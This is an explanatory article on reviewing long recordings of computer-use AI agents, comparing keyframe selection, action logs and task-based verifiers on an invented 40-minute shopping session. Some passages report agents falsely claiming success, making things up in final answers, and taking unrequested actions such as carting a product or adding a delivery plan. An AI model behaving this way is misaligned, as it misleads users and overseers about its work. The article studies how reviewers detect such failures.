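# Navigating long computer-use agent recordings: keyframes, timelines and action-indexed scrubbing

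## What a recording of a computer-use agent contains and what a reviewer needs from it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A user gives it a task in plain language, such as filing an expense claim, and the agent works through the same windows and web pages a person would use. These sessions can be long. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

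Reviewers can use a screen recording to find out what an agent did, but few will watch all of it. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of these sessions, points out that expert review of long sessions is expensive. Reviewers therefore use condensed views, which leave out, speed up or rearrange part of the recording. A condensed view might show selected still frames or skip the stretches where nothing happens. How well it works depends on what the recording contains and what the reviewer is trying to find out.

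### The agent loop

The agent works in a loop. A program sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a string to type. The program carries out the action on a real or virtual desktop and sends back a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model replies without an action or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

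Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for running Claude models as computer-use agents, lists 17 actions that the model can request. They include clicks, drags, scrolling, key presses, zooming into part of the screen and waiting up to 300 seconds. The model receives screenshots rather than live video, so it misses anything that appears and disappears between two of them.

Current agents often take several actions per screenshot. Claude can return a short sequence of actions (a batch) in one response, and only a screenshot or a zoom has to produce an image. OpenAI describes a similar loop, in which one screenshot follows an ordered list of actions. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends that the model write code to drive the interface, and one piece of code can hold many clicks along with loops and conditions. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026)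 found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest tested reasoning setting, averaged 194 actions per task in 53 batches on OSWorld 2.0.

### The records a session can leave

Continuous video records the screen at some frame rate, including frames the agent never received. A set of step screenshots is much smaller because it contains only the images the agent loop produced as it ran. The action log is a time-stamped list of the clicks, keystrokes, scrolls and page loads that the agent issued. Some systems, such as OSWorld, the benchmark that OSWorld 2.0 extends, save all three for each run.

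Some recordings look like video but store changes to the page as structured events, and the replay rebuilds the page from them. Cloudflare's *Session recording*, a feature for replaying automated browser sessions, works this way. Its replay leaves content drawn on a canvas element blank and omits frames embedded from other sites. By default, it also masks the contents of input fields, so a reviewer can't see what an agent typed into a form.

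The action log lists what the agent asked for, which may not be what happened. The labelling scheme in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates an action's function, such as selecting a button, from its consequence, such as the dialog box closing. The log shows only the function, so the reviewer also needs the screen, or the state of the files and accounts that the agent was changing, to see the consequence. When the agent works by writing code, even the list of clicks may be missing unless the desktop keeps its own record of mouse and keyboard input.

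### Steps and the frames around them

A step is one agent action together with the screen before and after it, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in a session. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, write a trajectory as

(*I*, ⟨*s*₀, *a*₀⟩, ⟨*s*₁, *a*₁⟩, …, ⟨*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ⟩),

where *I* is the instruction, each *s* is a state of the screen and each *a* is the action taken in that state. Usage varies, so counts of steps need care. Aggarwal and colleagues call a whole batch one step: clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter in a single request makes one step in their count and three in the sense used here.

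The pre-action frame shows the screen just before an action, and the post-action frame shows it once the action's effect should be visible. Both require choosing exactly when to capture the screen.

When Wang and colleagues turned screen videos of people at work into training data, they had to choose which frame would represent the screen before each action. For a mouse click, they went back to the moment before the mouse began to move and took the last visibly different frame before that. A later frame would show the cursor already on the button, which would reveal to the model where to click. A human reviewer may well want the later frame because it shows where the agent is about to click.

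The screenshot taken after an action can come too early to show the action's effect. Aggarwal and colleagues found that typical setups take 2 to 3 seconds from action to screenshot. Most of that is a fixed two-second pause, which happens to give the application time to respond. They built a faster system that returned the screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one run, the agent opened a Save As dialog, but the next screenshot did not show it. A second screenshot, requested 5.8 seconds later with no action in between, showed the dialog open. A reviewer who saw only the first screenshot could easily conclude that the command had failed.

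Screens also change without any action. OSWorld 2.0 includes tasks where the screen changes between the agent's observation and its next action, and others where a new email arrives midway and alters the task. In those cases, the last screenshot the agent received differs from the frame just before the action. A reviewer can use the screenshot to help explain why the agent clicked and the frame to see what it clicked on.

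### A worked session

Nobody ran the following session. It is an invention, with errors chosen so that different techniques catch and miss different ones.

A user asks an agent to order ten boxes of paper for under $300 and to enter the cost in a spreadsheet. The recording of the task lasts 40 minutes at 10 frames a second, so it has 24,000 frames, each 1920 by 1080 pixels. The agent takes 160 actions. For 25 of those minutes, the agent does nothing visible because the model is computing its next action or a page is loading.

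These figures are plausible, though slow for the end of 2026. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged between 149 and 194 actions per OSWorld 2.0 task, but at its two highest reasoning settings it needed only about 15 to 21 minutes. An older agent timed in *OSWorld-Human* (2025) took over 40 minutes on one task, most of it spent on planning and reflection.

The session holds five errors:

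- (A) The basket contains a delivery plan that the user did not request. It is visible for 3 seconds.
- (B) A box for automatic renewal, 20 by 20 pixels, comes ticked by default. The agent never touches it.
- (C) The agent types a wrong digit in the spreadsheet, and the digit stays visible.
- (D) A warning appears for 4 seconds while the agent waits.
- (E) The agent saves the spreadsheet and the save fails, with no sign on screen.

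Each error leaves different traces:

| Error | Video | One screenshot per step | Action log | Shop account and saved file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivery plan | 30 frames | Only if a capture falls within the 3 seconds | Clicks at coordinates, no item names | The plan, as part of the order |
| B: renewal box | 400 pixels per frame while the box is on screen | The same 400 pixels, if a capture includes the box | Nothing | An active renewal |
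| C: wrong digit | Many frames | Later captures of the sheet | The digits as typed | Nothing, if no save succeeded |
| D: warning | 40 frames | Only if a capture falls within the 4 seconds | A wait or a gap | Depends on the warning |
| E: failed save | Nothing | Nothing | The save command | An outdated file, or none |

A reviewer cannot find error E by watching the video, however carefully. The log is misleading because it contains a save command that looks like success, so the reviewer has to open the file to find the error.

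### Four review tasks

*Checking the result* means deciding whether the agent did what the user asked. Much of the best evidence for this is outside the recording. The scripts that score computer-use benchmarks check, for example, a database record or the contents of a file, and OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely only on the model's final answer.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ranked the evidence for their reviewers: the state of the environment first, before-and-after screenshots second, and the agent's own notes last. Reviewers could never use the notes to overrule what the environment showed. The audit of 165 web tasks under four GPT-5.5 setups found 47 successful runs that the automatic scorer had rejected, often because of the answer's format. The reviewers re-examined only rejected runs, so the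 audit did not measure how many failed runs the scorer had accepted.

*Finding a known moment* is the easiest of the four. The reviewer already has a target, such as the click that placed the order, and wants to reach it quickly. A time-stamped log is often enough. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, used a program to extract facts from the log, such as which products an agent visited, and reserved human readers for questions about the agent's reasoning.

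*Finding where a failure began* starts with a session the reviewer knows went wrong. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had annotators work backwards from the final failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error, skipping steps that only inherited one. Two annotators, working separately, chose the same step in 85.8% of 204 failed sessions. This agreement is high, but the annotators were checking diagnoses that a model had drafted, which may have raised it. Gan and colleagues looked for the "first consequential error", which they define as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the chance of finishing within the remaining action budget. Error B is an omission. The agent never acted on the renewal box, so a reviewer who goes from action to action will find no entry for it.

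*Looking for errors nobody has named* is the open-ended task. In the CAVEAT study, one researcher first read a subset of the sessions without a coding scheme and noted wherever the agent departed from the user's request. The researcher then applied a fixed list of codes to all 200 sessions. If the list had come first, the study would have counted only the problems its designers had already thought of. People find this kind of review hard, and participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small errors that had real effects.

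A technique can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, because every condensed view rests on a guess about what matters. Searching the on-screen text for "total" takes a reviewer to the checkout page in seconds, but a reviewer will find the delivery plan this way only if they already suspect there is one. Cutting the idle time shortens the worked session from 40 minutes to 15 and keeps every action, which suits a reviewer tracing a failure back through the agent's steps, but it also removes the warning (D). Keeping one frame before and one after each action leaves 320 frames, 1.3% of the video. The renewal box may well be in some of them, but it is hard to see in a thumbnail 320 pixels wide, where it is about 3 pixels across.

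### Measures

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. It should run from opening the session to giving a verdict, including rewinding and checks outside the recording, because a tool that halves viewing time may not save time overall if the reviewer has to go back to the full video twice.

"Errors found" is the share of a session's errors that the reviewer reports. Measuring it requires knowing all the errors beforehand, usually by planting them or by going through the session exhaustively. The measure treats all errors alike, so it helps to keep a separate count of consequential errors, meaning those that change the result or have an effect the user would object to.

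False acceptance happens when a reviewer passes a session that failed. The same term covers a verifier, an automated judge that decides from the evidence whether the agent did its task. The rate is

false acceptance rate = failed sessions passed ÷ all failed sessions.

The false acceptance rate is easy to miscalculate because its denominator is the number of failed sessions, not the number of passed ones. Suppose 20 of 100 sessions failed, and a reviewer passes 5 of those along with all 80 good ones. The false acceptance rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, although only 5 of the 85 passed sessions (about 6%) are bad. The 6% would shrink with a better agent, even if the reviewer is no more careful. Rejections of successful sessions need a separate count, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

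Confidence when wrong is the average confidence reviewers state on their incorrect verdicts. It matters because doubt prompts people to take a second look. Suppose a reviewer of the worked session watches the 15-minute version, sees the order confirmation, notices the wrong digit, corrects it in their own copy of the figures and passes the session, 95% sure. This quick review has found one of the five errors and accepted a failed session, and the reviewer is too confident to see a reason to open the file.

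## Choosing keyframes by screen change and by action

A keyframe is a frame that represents a stretch of the recording. If a reviewer looks at 320 keyframes from the worked session instead of all 24,000 frames, each keyframe represents 74 other frames on average, and the quality of the review depends on how closely they resemble it. Software can choose keyframes by measuring how much the picture changes or by looking up when the agent acted. The older methods use only the picture because they were developed from work on filmed video, which has no action log.

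### Even spacing

The simplest method keeps one frame every few seconds. It ignores what is on screen, so its chance of missing an event is easy to calculate. If keyframes are *T* seconds apart, an event that lasts *L* seconds, where *L* is shorter than *T*, has an *L*/*T* chance of appearing in one. Spreading 320 frames over 40 minutes gives a gap of 7.5 seconds. The delivery plan (A), visible for 3 seconds, then has a 40% chance of appearing, and the warning (D) has a 53% chance. To be sure of seeing both, a reviewer needs a frame every 3 seconds, or 800 frames.

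Kuncheva, Gunn and Yousefi (2017), in *On the Evaluation of Video Keyframe Summaries using User Ground Truth*, treat evenly spaced keyframes as the baseline that a cleverer method should beat, and complain that studies of keyframe selection tend to leave it out. In screen recordings, fixed intervals often land in the middle of an animation or skip a brief interaction, according to *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns software tutorial videos into training data for agents.

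### Thresholds on change

Frame differencing keeps a frame when enough of the picture has changed:

*d* = pixels that differ from the last keyframe ÷ all pixels; keep the frame if *d* ≥ *α*.

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a program that monitors the screen between an agent's steps. It samples the screen about three times a second and skips a sample if fewer than 1% of the pixels (the threshold *α*) have changed since the last keyframe. The check takes less than a millisecond, and a static screen produces no keyframes. Because the program compares each sample with the last keyframe instead of the previous frame, slow changes add up until they cross the threshold.

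On the worked session's screen of 2,073,600 pixels, 1% is 20,736 pixels, or a square 144 pixels on a side. The renewal box (B) covers 400 pixels, about 0.02%, so the program would treat the ticked and unticked versions of the page as the same picture. A loading spinner 32 pixels square covers 1,024 pixels, more than twice the area of the box. If the threshold were low enough to detect a change in the box, the program would also detect changes repeatedly while a page loads. Li and Shi list spinners and blinking cursors among the things that interfere with simple differencing.

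The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a less literal comparison. It scores two images *x* and *y* on brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2 μ(*x*) μ(*y*) + C₁) × (2 cov(*x*, *y*) + C₂)] ÷ [(μ(*x*)² + μ(*y*)² + C₁) × (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of an image, var is its variance, and cov is the covariance of the two images. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical images score 1. Software usually calculates the index in small windows across the picture and averages the results, so a little noise or a slight shift in colour affects the score less than it would affect a count of changed pixels.

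*GIFdroid* (Feng and Chen, 2021) uses this index to find keyframes in phone recordings. (The paper prints a plus sign between the two factors in the numerator, but the index multiplies them.) GIFdroid compares the brightness values of each frame with those of the frame before. Similarity drops sharply when a tap opens a new page, while scrolling and other animations show up as a slower recovery. GIFdroid takes its keyframe from the steady stretch that follows, defined as at least five frames with a similarity of 0.95 or more, so the reviewer sees a fully drawn page instead of a half-loaded one.

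GIFdroid's similarity threshold of 0.95 came from a small pilot study on phone recordings, and it suits screens where a tap replaces most of the picture. Desktop changes often affect a smaller part of the screen. Suppose the warning in the worked session measures 400 by 100 pixels, or 1.9% of the screen. Even if similarity fell to zero everywhere in the warning, the average for the whole frame would stay at about 0.98. GIFdroid's rule would therefore miss the change, while the 1% pixel threshold would detect it.

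### Clustering

Clustering groups similar frames from anywhere in the recording and keeps one from each group. Carvajal, McCool and Sanderson (2014), in *Summarisation of Short-Term and Long-Term Videos using Texture and Colour*, give a typical recipe:

1. Sample one frame per second and discard frames that are nearly a single colour.
2. Describe each frame by a histogram, which records how much of the picture has each colour or texture.
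3. Count how often two consecutive frames differ by more than a threshold. That count sets the number of clusters, *K*.
4. Sort the frames into *K* clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places each frame with the nearest cluster average.
5. Keep the frame closest to each average, drop near-duplicates and put the rest back in time order.

This approach cut 14 hours of underwater footage, in which biologists were looking for a rare fish, by a factor of 27 with little loss of information.

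This recipe can miss mistakes because it picks the most typical frame in each cluster, the one closest to the average, and an error often makes a frame untypical. In the worked session, the warning shifts at most 1.9% of the colour histogram between bins, a distance of about 0.03. Carvajal and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 on short videos and from 0.025 to 0.1 on the underwater ones, so only their lowest setting, 0.025, would register the warning. Clustering can also merge repeat visits, so if the agent opens the basket twice and something has changed in between, the reviewer may see only one of the two views.

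Scoring can suffer from the same insensitivity. Kuncheva and colleagues compare a set of keyframes with a set chosen by a person, count two frames as a match if the distance between them is below a threshold, and calculate

*F* = 2*m* ÷ (*N*₁ + *N*₂),

where *m* is the number of matched pairs and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two sets. They concluded that simple colour histograms are good enough for the matching, but their test videos were not screen recordings. On a screen, a basket with an unwanted delivery plan and one without it could easily count as a match, so a summary that left out the error could still score perfectly.

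### Why methods for filmed scenes do poorly on screens

The size of a screen change is a less reliable sign of its importance in software than in film, where a large change usually means a new shot and a tiny one usually means nothing. Scrolling moves almost every pixel while the page stays the same, and changing one digit in a spreadsheet can change the outcome of a task. Xie and colleagues point out that scrolling and similar movement can change so much of the frame that they obscure the small local changes caused by real interactions.

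For *GUI-WORLD*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) assembled 12,379 videos of people using software. They had annotators pick the keyframes by hand for everything except the Android clips. They explained that extraction algorithms tend to do badly when frames barely differ, as when the mouse cursor moves slightly.

They also tested how the choice of frames affected GPT-4o's answers to questions about the videos, which a language model scored from 1 to 5. Hand-picked frames scored 3.57, and evenly spaced frames, which are chosen without regard to image content, scored 3.44. Frames from Katna, a general-purpose extraction program, scored lowest at 3.30. Two versions of a selector that uses image features learned for robotics scored 3.58 and 3.61, about the same as the hand-picked frames. The comparison is a little unfair to the annotators, who picked fewer than seven frames per video on average,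 while every other method supplied ten. The questions also tested general understanding of the videos, so the scores are weak evidence of how many errors each set of frames would reveal.

Reviewing bug reports is closer to reviewing agent recordings, because a developer who receives a screen recording of a crash also has to work out what happened and where it went wrong. Feng and Chen had annotators mark 289 keyframes in 61 phone recordings. Their tool, GIFdroid, found 90.4% of them, and 85.8% of the frames it chose were correct.

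*ViBR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that replaces SSIM with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, and compares frames using the numerical description CLIP produces for each. The test used 75 phone recordings containing 834 user actions and counted a boundary as correct if it fell within five frames of the true one. The table gives both studies' F1 scores, which combine the share of selected keyframes or boundaries that are correct with the share of true ones found.

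| Method | Designed for | Keyframes, 61 recordings | Action boundaries, 75 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hecate | General video | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ILS-SUMM | General video | 0.37 | not tested |
| TransNetV2 | General video | not tested | 0.41 |
| PySceneDetect | General video | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GIFdroid | Phone screens | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ViBR | Phone screens | not tested | 0.86 |

The gap between general tools and screen-specific ones is far larger than the gap between SSIM and CLIP. ViBR's advantage comes partly from cases where a tap opens an overlay that keeps most of the old page's layout and brightness. SSIM scores the frames before and after the tap as similar, even though the user is now looking at something different.

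GIFdroid and ViBR share most of their remaining errors. When a page loads slowly, they can mistake a late-loading image for a second event. Advertisements and videos keep the screen changing, so GIFdroid never finds a steady frame and ViBR reports actions that didn't happen. GIFdroid also misses a page if the user taps before it has finished loading, which could happen often when an agent runs actions in batches.

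GIFdroid's recordings were also short, at 30 to 305 frames. *Read It, Don't Watch It* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested a related tool, CAPdroid, on recordings closer to an agent session. In these 439 ten-minute recordings, a program operated Android apps and logged its own actions. CAPdroid divides each recording into taps, scrolls and typing by the shape of the similarity curve. Its clips had an overlap score of 0.84 with the true ones, against 0.70 for the best alternative, and it classified the type of action correctly 93% of the time.

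CAPdroid's success depends partly on the on-screen keyboards that phones use. Typing and tapping can produce similar curves, so CAPdroid confirms typing by checking the screen for strings such as "qwert", which indicate that a keyboard is open. A desktop agent's recording normally doesn't show one.

### Looking for local change

One remedy is to measure change in small areas. Xie and colleagues divide each frame into a grid, score each moment by the largest change in any one cell, and lower the score when the whole screen changes. On a grid of 16 by 9 cells, each cell of the worked session's screen would hold 14,400 pixels. The renewal box would fill 2.8% of a cell, so its change from empty to ticked would stand out. The spinner would fill 7% and would also stand out.

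To separate useful changes from noise, their system raises the score of changes near the mouse cursor and lowers the score of those farther away. This helps a reviewer find the effects of clicks, but it makes the warning in the worked session harder to find, because no click caused it and it could appear anywhere on the screen.

No measure of screen change, local or otherwise, can single out error B, because the box was already ticked when it appeared. It appeared only as part of a full-page change, which the grid method scores lower.

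Other systems look for changes in content rather than in pixels. *Scalable Video-to-Dataset Generation for Cross-Platform Mobile Agents* (2025) samples four frames per second and looks for changes in their text. That would suit the delivery plan and the warning, which are mostly text, but not a ticked box, which adds no words. In *Bridging VideoQA and Video-Guided Agentic Tasks via Generalized Keyframe Extraction* (2026), a vision-language model compares the gaps between the frames chosen so far and picks the one with the most important change in the interface, "even if visually subtle". The model judges each gap by its first and last frames, so it can miss a warning that appears and disappears between them. Such brief events are also the ones a reviewer is least likely to find alone.

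Li and Shi compared even spacing at two rates, random selection, pixel differencing and a CLIP-based filter on browser tasks with moving content, and agents did about equally well with all of them. Those agents received up to five keyframes for each interval of 3 to 5 seconds, so almost any method would catch a warning that lasts 4 seconds. The choice of method matters more for a reviewer who sees one frame every 7.5 seconds and could miss that warning.

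### Selecting frames from the action log

An action log removes the need to guess when something happened. The software can look up each action's time and take the frames around it.

Logs of human computer use need condensing first, because a single task can produce thousands of small input events. Wang and colleagues use rules to do this. They keep only the start and end of each mouse movement and treat it as a lead-in to the click or drag that follows. They sum consecutive scrolls in the same direction, join key presses into strings of text, and turn combinations such as Ctrl+C into single commands. They then match each remaining action with a frame from just before it, and add a frame for the end of the task. An agent's log usually needs little of this because the agent already issues complete clicks and strings.

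In a frame taken just before an action, the cursor's position can reveal the target. OpenCUA avoids this by using a frame from before the mouse moved. Xie and colleagues also note that menus and confirmation boxes often close when clicked, so a frame taken slightly late may no longer show the clicked item. They search backwards for the latest frame in which the layout matches the moment of the action, the target is fully visible, and the cursor is somewhere else. If no frame qualifies, they keep the ordinary pre-action frame and flag the step for checking.

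This matters for review as well as training, because a reviewer judging whether a click was sensible should see the choices that were open at the time. If the frame shows the cursor already on one button, or the menu gone, what the agent went on to do influences the reviewer's judgement.

Capturing a frame after an action requires deciding how long to wait. *Screencast-Based Analysis of User-Perceived GUI Responsiveness* (2025) distinguishes the response frame, where the first visible feedback appears, from the finish frame, where the screen becomes stable. It finds them by calculating SSIM between consecutive frames and using an outlier detector to identify unusually large changes. The first such change marks the response and the last marks the finish. A reviewer who wants to see an action's result will usually want the finish frame, but a brief message can appear and disappear between the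 two frames.

*Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that chooses keyframes while a person works. It takes a frame after a click, the end of a drag or scroll, a keyboard shortcut, or a switch of window or tab. For clicks, shortcuts and switches, it can reuse an earlier keyframe up to 1.5 seconds old as the "before" frame. For the "after" frame, it can wait until two consecutive samples look stable, up to a time limit. *Work2Skill* warns that, because of this limit, an "after" frame does not prove the interface has finished updating.

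A frame for every keystroke would be useless, so the recorder takes one when the user submits the text or, by default, once a stretch of typing reaches eight characters. A short number in a spreadsheet cell has fewer than eight, so capturing the wrong digit (C) would depend on the recorder detecting that the user had submitted the entry.

### Working without a log

Some recordings have no log. Training pipelines built on online tutorials always face this problem, and *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves it by using the audio as well as the video.

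Their system transcribes the narration with timestamps and splits it into clauses at words such as "then" and "next". A clause containing an action word, such as "click" or "drag", produces a spoken trigger. Separately, the video tool FFmpeg scores how much the picture changes, and a score above a threshold produces a visual trigger. The system keeps a pair when the two fall close enough together:

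|*t*(spoken) − *t*(visual)| ≤ *T*.

An AI model then examines each pair alongside the transcript and the surrounding frames. It can reject changes that were not operations and add, remove, split or merge candidates before another pass labels the actions.

Requiring both signals filters out moments when a presenter says "click" while explaining a slide, or when an advertisement moves while nobody is doing anything. It also makes the results depend heavily on *T*, because narrators often speak before or after they act. Xie and colleagues face the same mismatch, but they use action words only to raise the score of a nearby visual change, so a silent click can still produce a keyframe. The stricter rule misses that click unless the model's recheck restores it.

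Most agent recordings have no narration. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) works without it by training a model to infer the action from two consecutive screens. The model was trained on about 600,000 recorded transitions from web pages and chooses among six possible actions, including a click, typing and waiting. This can rebuild a rough log from pictures alone, but it can't recover an action that left the screen unchanged, so the failed save (E) in the worked session would look like waiting.

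### What each method keeps from the worked session

The table assumes that the basket fills the screen for 3 seconds between the click that opens it and the next click, and that the warning measures 400 by 100 pixels. "In view" means that at least one keyframe is likely to show the checkout page with the renewal box on it, although nothing in the method would draw attention to the box.

| Method | A: delivery plan | B: renewal box | C: wrong digit | D: warning | E: failed save |
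|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame every 7.5 seconds | 40% chance | In view | Yes | 53% chance | No |
| 1% of pixels changed | Yes | In view | Once something larger changes | Yes | No |
| SSIM below 0.95, then steady | Yes | In view | Only if the sheet is redrawn later | No | No |
| One frame per cluster | Only if the basket forms its own cluster | In view | Depends which frame of the sheet is typical | Unlikely | No |
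| Before and after each action | Yes | In view | Yes | Only if an action falls within the 4 seconds | No |

Action frames and change frames miss different events, so it helps to use both. The log locates the basket and the typed digit, and the pixel threshold catches the warning that appeared while the agent was waiting. Xie and colleagues similarly give the model that reads their tutorials sharp before-and-after pairs for the likely actions, along with a steady stream of small, low-resolution frames for context.

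Even then, the renewal box is hard to find, because only a method that starts from the user's request would be likely to select it.

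## Choosing frames by their relevance to the task

A reviewer can use the user's request to decide which frames to look at. In the worked session, the useful frames are the ones that show the quantity, the price and the spreadsheet cell. Software can do the same by turning the request into a list of requirements and rating each screenshot against it.

Most work on choosing frames by relevance comes from people building verifiers. A verifier is usually a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, and its designers have to decide which screenshots from a session to give it.

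### The last few frames

The simplest rule is to keep the last few screenshots, on the assumption that the end of a session shows its result. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V to judge each session from the task, the agent's answer and the last *k* screenshots. Its judgments agreed with people's 85.3% of the time. Those sessions had at most 15 steps, so a few final screenshots covered much of each one. In the worked session, which has 160 actions, the last five screenshots would all show the spreadsheet, and a judge would have to rely on the agent's account for everything about the order.

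*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of frames affects a judge's accuracy. The researchers collected 1,019 sessions from web, phone and desktop agents, had people label each one a success or a failure, and ran 27 models as judges. By default, a judge read the last five screenshots along with the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Switching to the last three screenshots, or to the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen moved each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend.

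The frames mattered little because the judges got most of their information from the text. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing the frames altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than running the same judge twice with some randomness in its output (6–9%).

A judge that relies on the text is easy to mislead, because agents often report success after failing. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, had a false acceptance rate of 11% on the full set and 30% on a subset of 284 hard sessions, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed about. Failures that a judge could detect only by reading the screen were harder to catch than planning failures, which tend to show up in the text.

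### One score per frame

Extra screenshots can make a model read the important one less well, even though giving the judge every screenshot ensures that nothing is left out. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 123 sessions in which a single screenshot was enough to decide the verdict. The input always included that screenshot, surrounded by increasing numbers of other screenshots from the same session. Among the sessions the judge passed, the share that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop, so the problem was the competing content rather than the length of the input. The judge was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected.

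WebJudge, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, developed for web agents, tries to keep the important intermediate screenshots and drop the rest. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and the minimum rating in a search for a restaurant.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a threshold.
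3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer because Xue and colleagues found that agents often made things up in it. WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments about 85% of the time.

A single score per screenshot doesn't record which key point it is relevant to. Suppose the agent in the worked session spends 30 steps in the spreadsheet and sees the order confirmation once. All 30 spreadsheet frames might score 5 while the confirmation scores 4. A threshold of 5 would remove the only evidence of what the order cost, and a threshold of 4 would keep all 31 frames, nearly all of them the same.

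### A score for every requirement

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, which scores every screenshot separately against each criterion for the task. The verifier first writes these criteria from the instruction alone. Earlier versions wrote and scored the criteria in a single step, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

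The criteria also have to stay close to the request. For a task that involved finding a concert and then songs by its performers, an early version added criteria for ticket prices and web links, which nobody had asked for, so it marked a successful session as a failure.

The verifier then builds a matrix **R** with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. The entry *R*(*t*, *i*) rates how relevant screenshot *t* is to criterion *i*, on a scale that runs up to 10 in the published example. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the *k* screenshots with the highest scores. Two rules favour recent evidence:

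- If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the verifier ignores earlier ones that score below 5.
- If two screenshots tie, the later one wins.

The matrix below uses invented scores for eight screenshots from the worked session, with *k* = 2. Bold marks the scores that get a screenshot selected.

| Screenshot | Ten boxes ordered | Total under $300 | Cost in spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
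| 1. Search results | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Product page | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Basket, with the delivery plan | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 4. Checkout, with the renewal box | **6** | **8** | 0 |
| 5. Order confirmation | **10** | **9** | 3 |
| 6. Empty spreadsheet | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 7. Spreadsheet with the cost typed in | 0 | 2 | **9** |
| 8. Spreadsheet after the save command | 0 | 2 | **9** |

In the first column, the confirmation scores 10, so the verifier ignores screenshots 1 and 2, which are earlier and score below 5. The basket and the checkout page tie for second place, and the checkout page ranks higher because it is later. In the second column, the confirmation and the checkout page have the two highest scores. The third column adds the last two views of the spreadsheet.

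The verifier ends up with screenshots 4, 5, 7 and 8. These are enough to catch the wrong digit (C), because the confirmation shows the true cost and the spreadsheet shows what the agent typed. They also include the checkout page with the renewal box (B), though no criterion covers renewals. The last four screenshots would have worked almost as well in this example, but in the full session, dozens of spreadsheet steps follow the order, so the last four would not include the confirmation.

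The basket frame is not selected, so the delivery plan (A) is left out too. With *k* = 3 the frame would be included, but the verifier would check it for the number of boxes and the price, and could easily miss an extra line.

Scoring takes one model call per screenshot, regardless of the number of criteria. A typical session with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed about 65 calls in total, 47 of them for scoring.

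### Errors that no requirement mentions

A reasonable list of criteria for buying paper wouldn't include "did not buy a delivery plan", because delivery plans aren't in the instruction and no list could rule out every possible extra. A method that is better at finding frames relevant to the request is therefore more likely to discard a frame that matters only because it shows something the user didn't request.

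The Universal Verifier therefore makes a separate pass over the session to look for unrequested actions with lasting effects. In a real example from Rosset and colleagues, the user asked an agent to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. The criteria covered only the comparison. When the pass finds such an action, it adds a criterion and deducts points, and the session almost always counts as a failure.

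This pass is meant to catch errors like the delivery plan. The renewal box is harder to catch because the agent never touched it. A check for unrequested actions may find none, even though submitting the order also accepted the renewal.

Side effects are hard to catch. For an earlier benchmark, *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 web sessions for success and, separately, for unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. A GPT-4o mini judge that saw the final screenshot found only 32% of the sessions with side effects, and about 14 of every 15 sessions it flagged had none. Without the screenshot it found 76%, but was wrong about a similar share of the sessions it flagged. That judge is now old and had no separate pass for side effects. Rosset and colleagues don't report how many side effects their own pass misses, so it is unclear how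 much better their pass does.

### What the comparison measured

Rosset and colleagues tested the three systems on sessions from Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own annotators labelled 140 sessions, and contractors working through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The two sets form the benchmark CUAVerifierBench.

On the first set, the false acceptance rate was 0.45 for WebVoyager's judge, 0.22 for WebJudge and 0.01 for the Universal Verifier. On the second, the rates were 0.60, 0.40 and 0.08 respectively.

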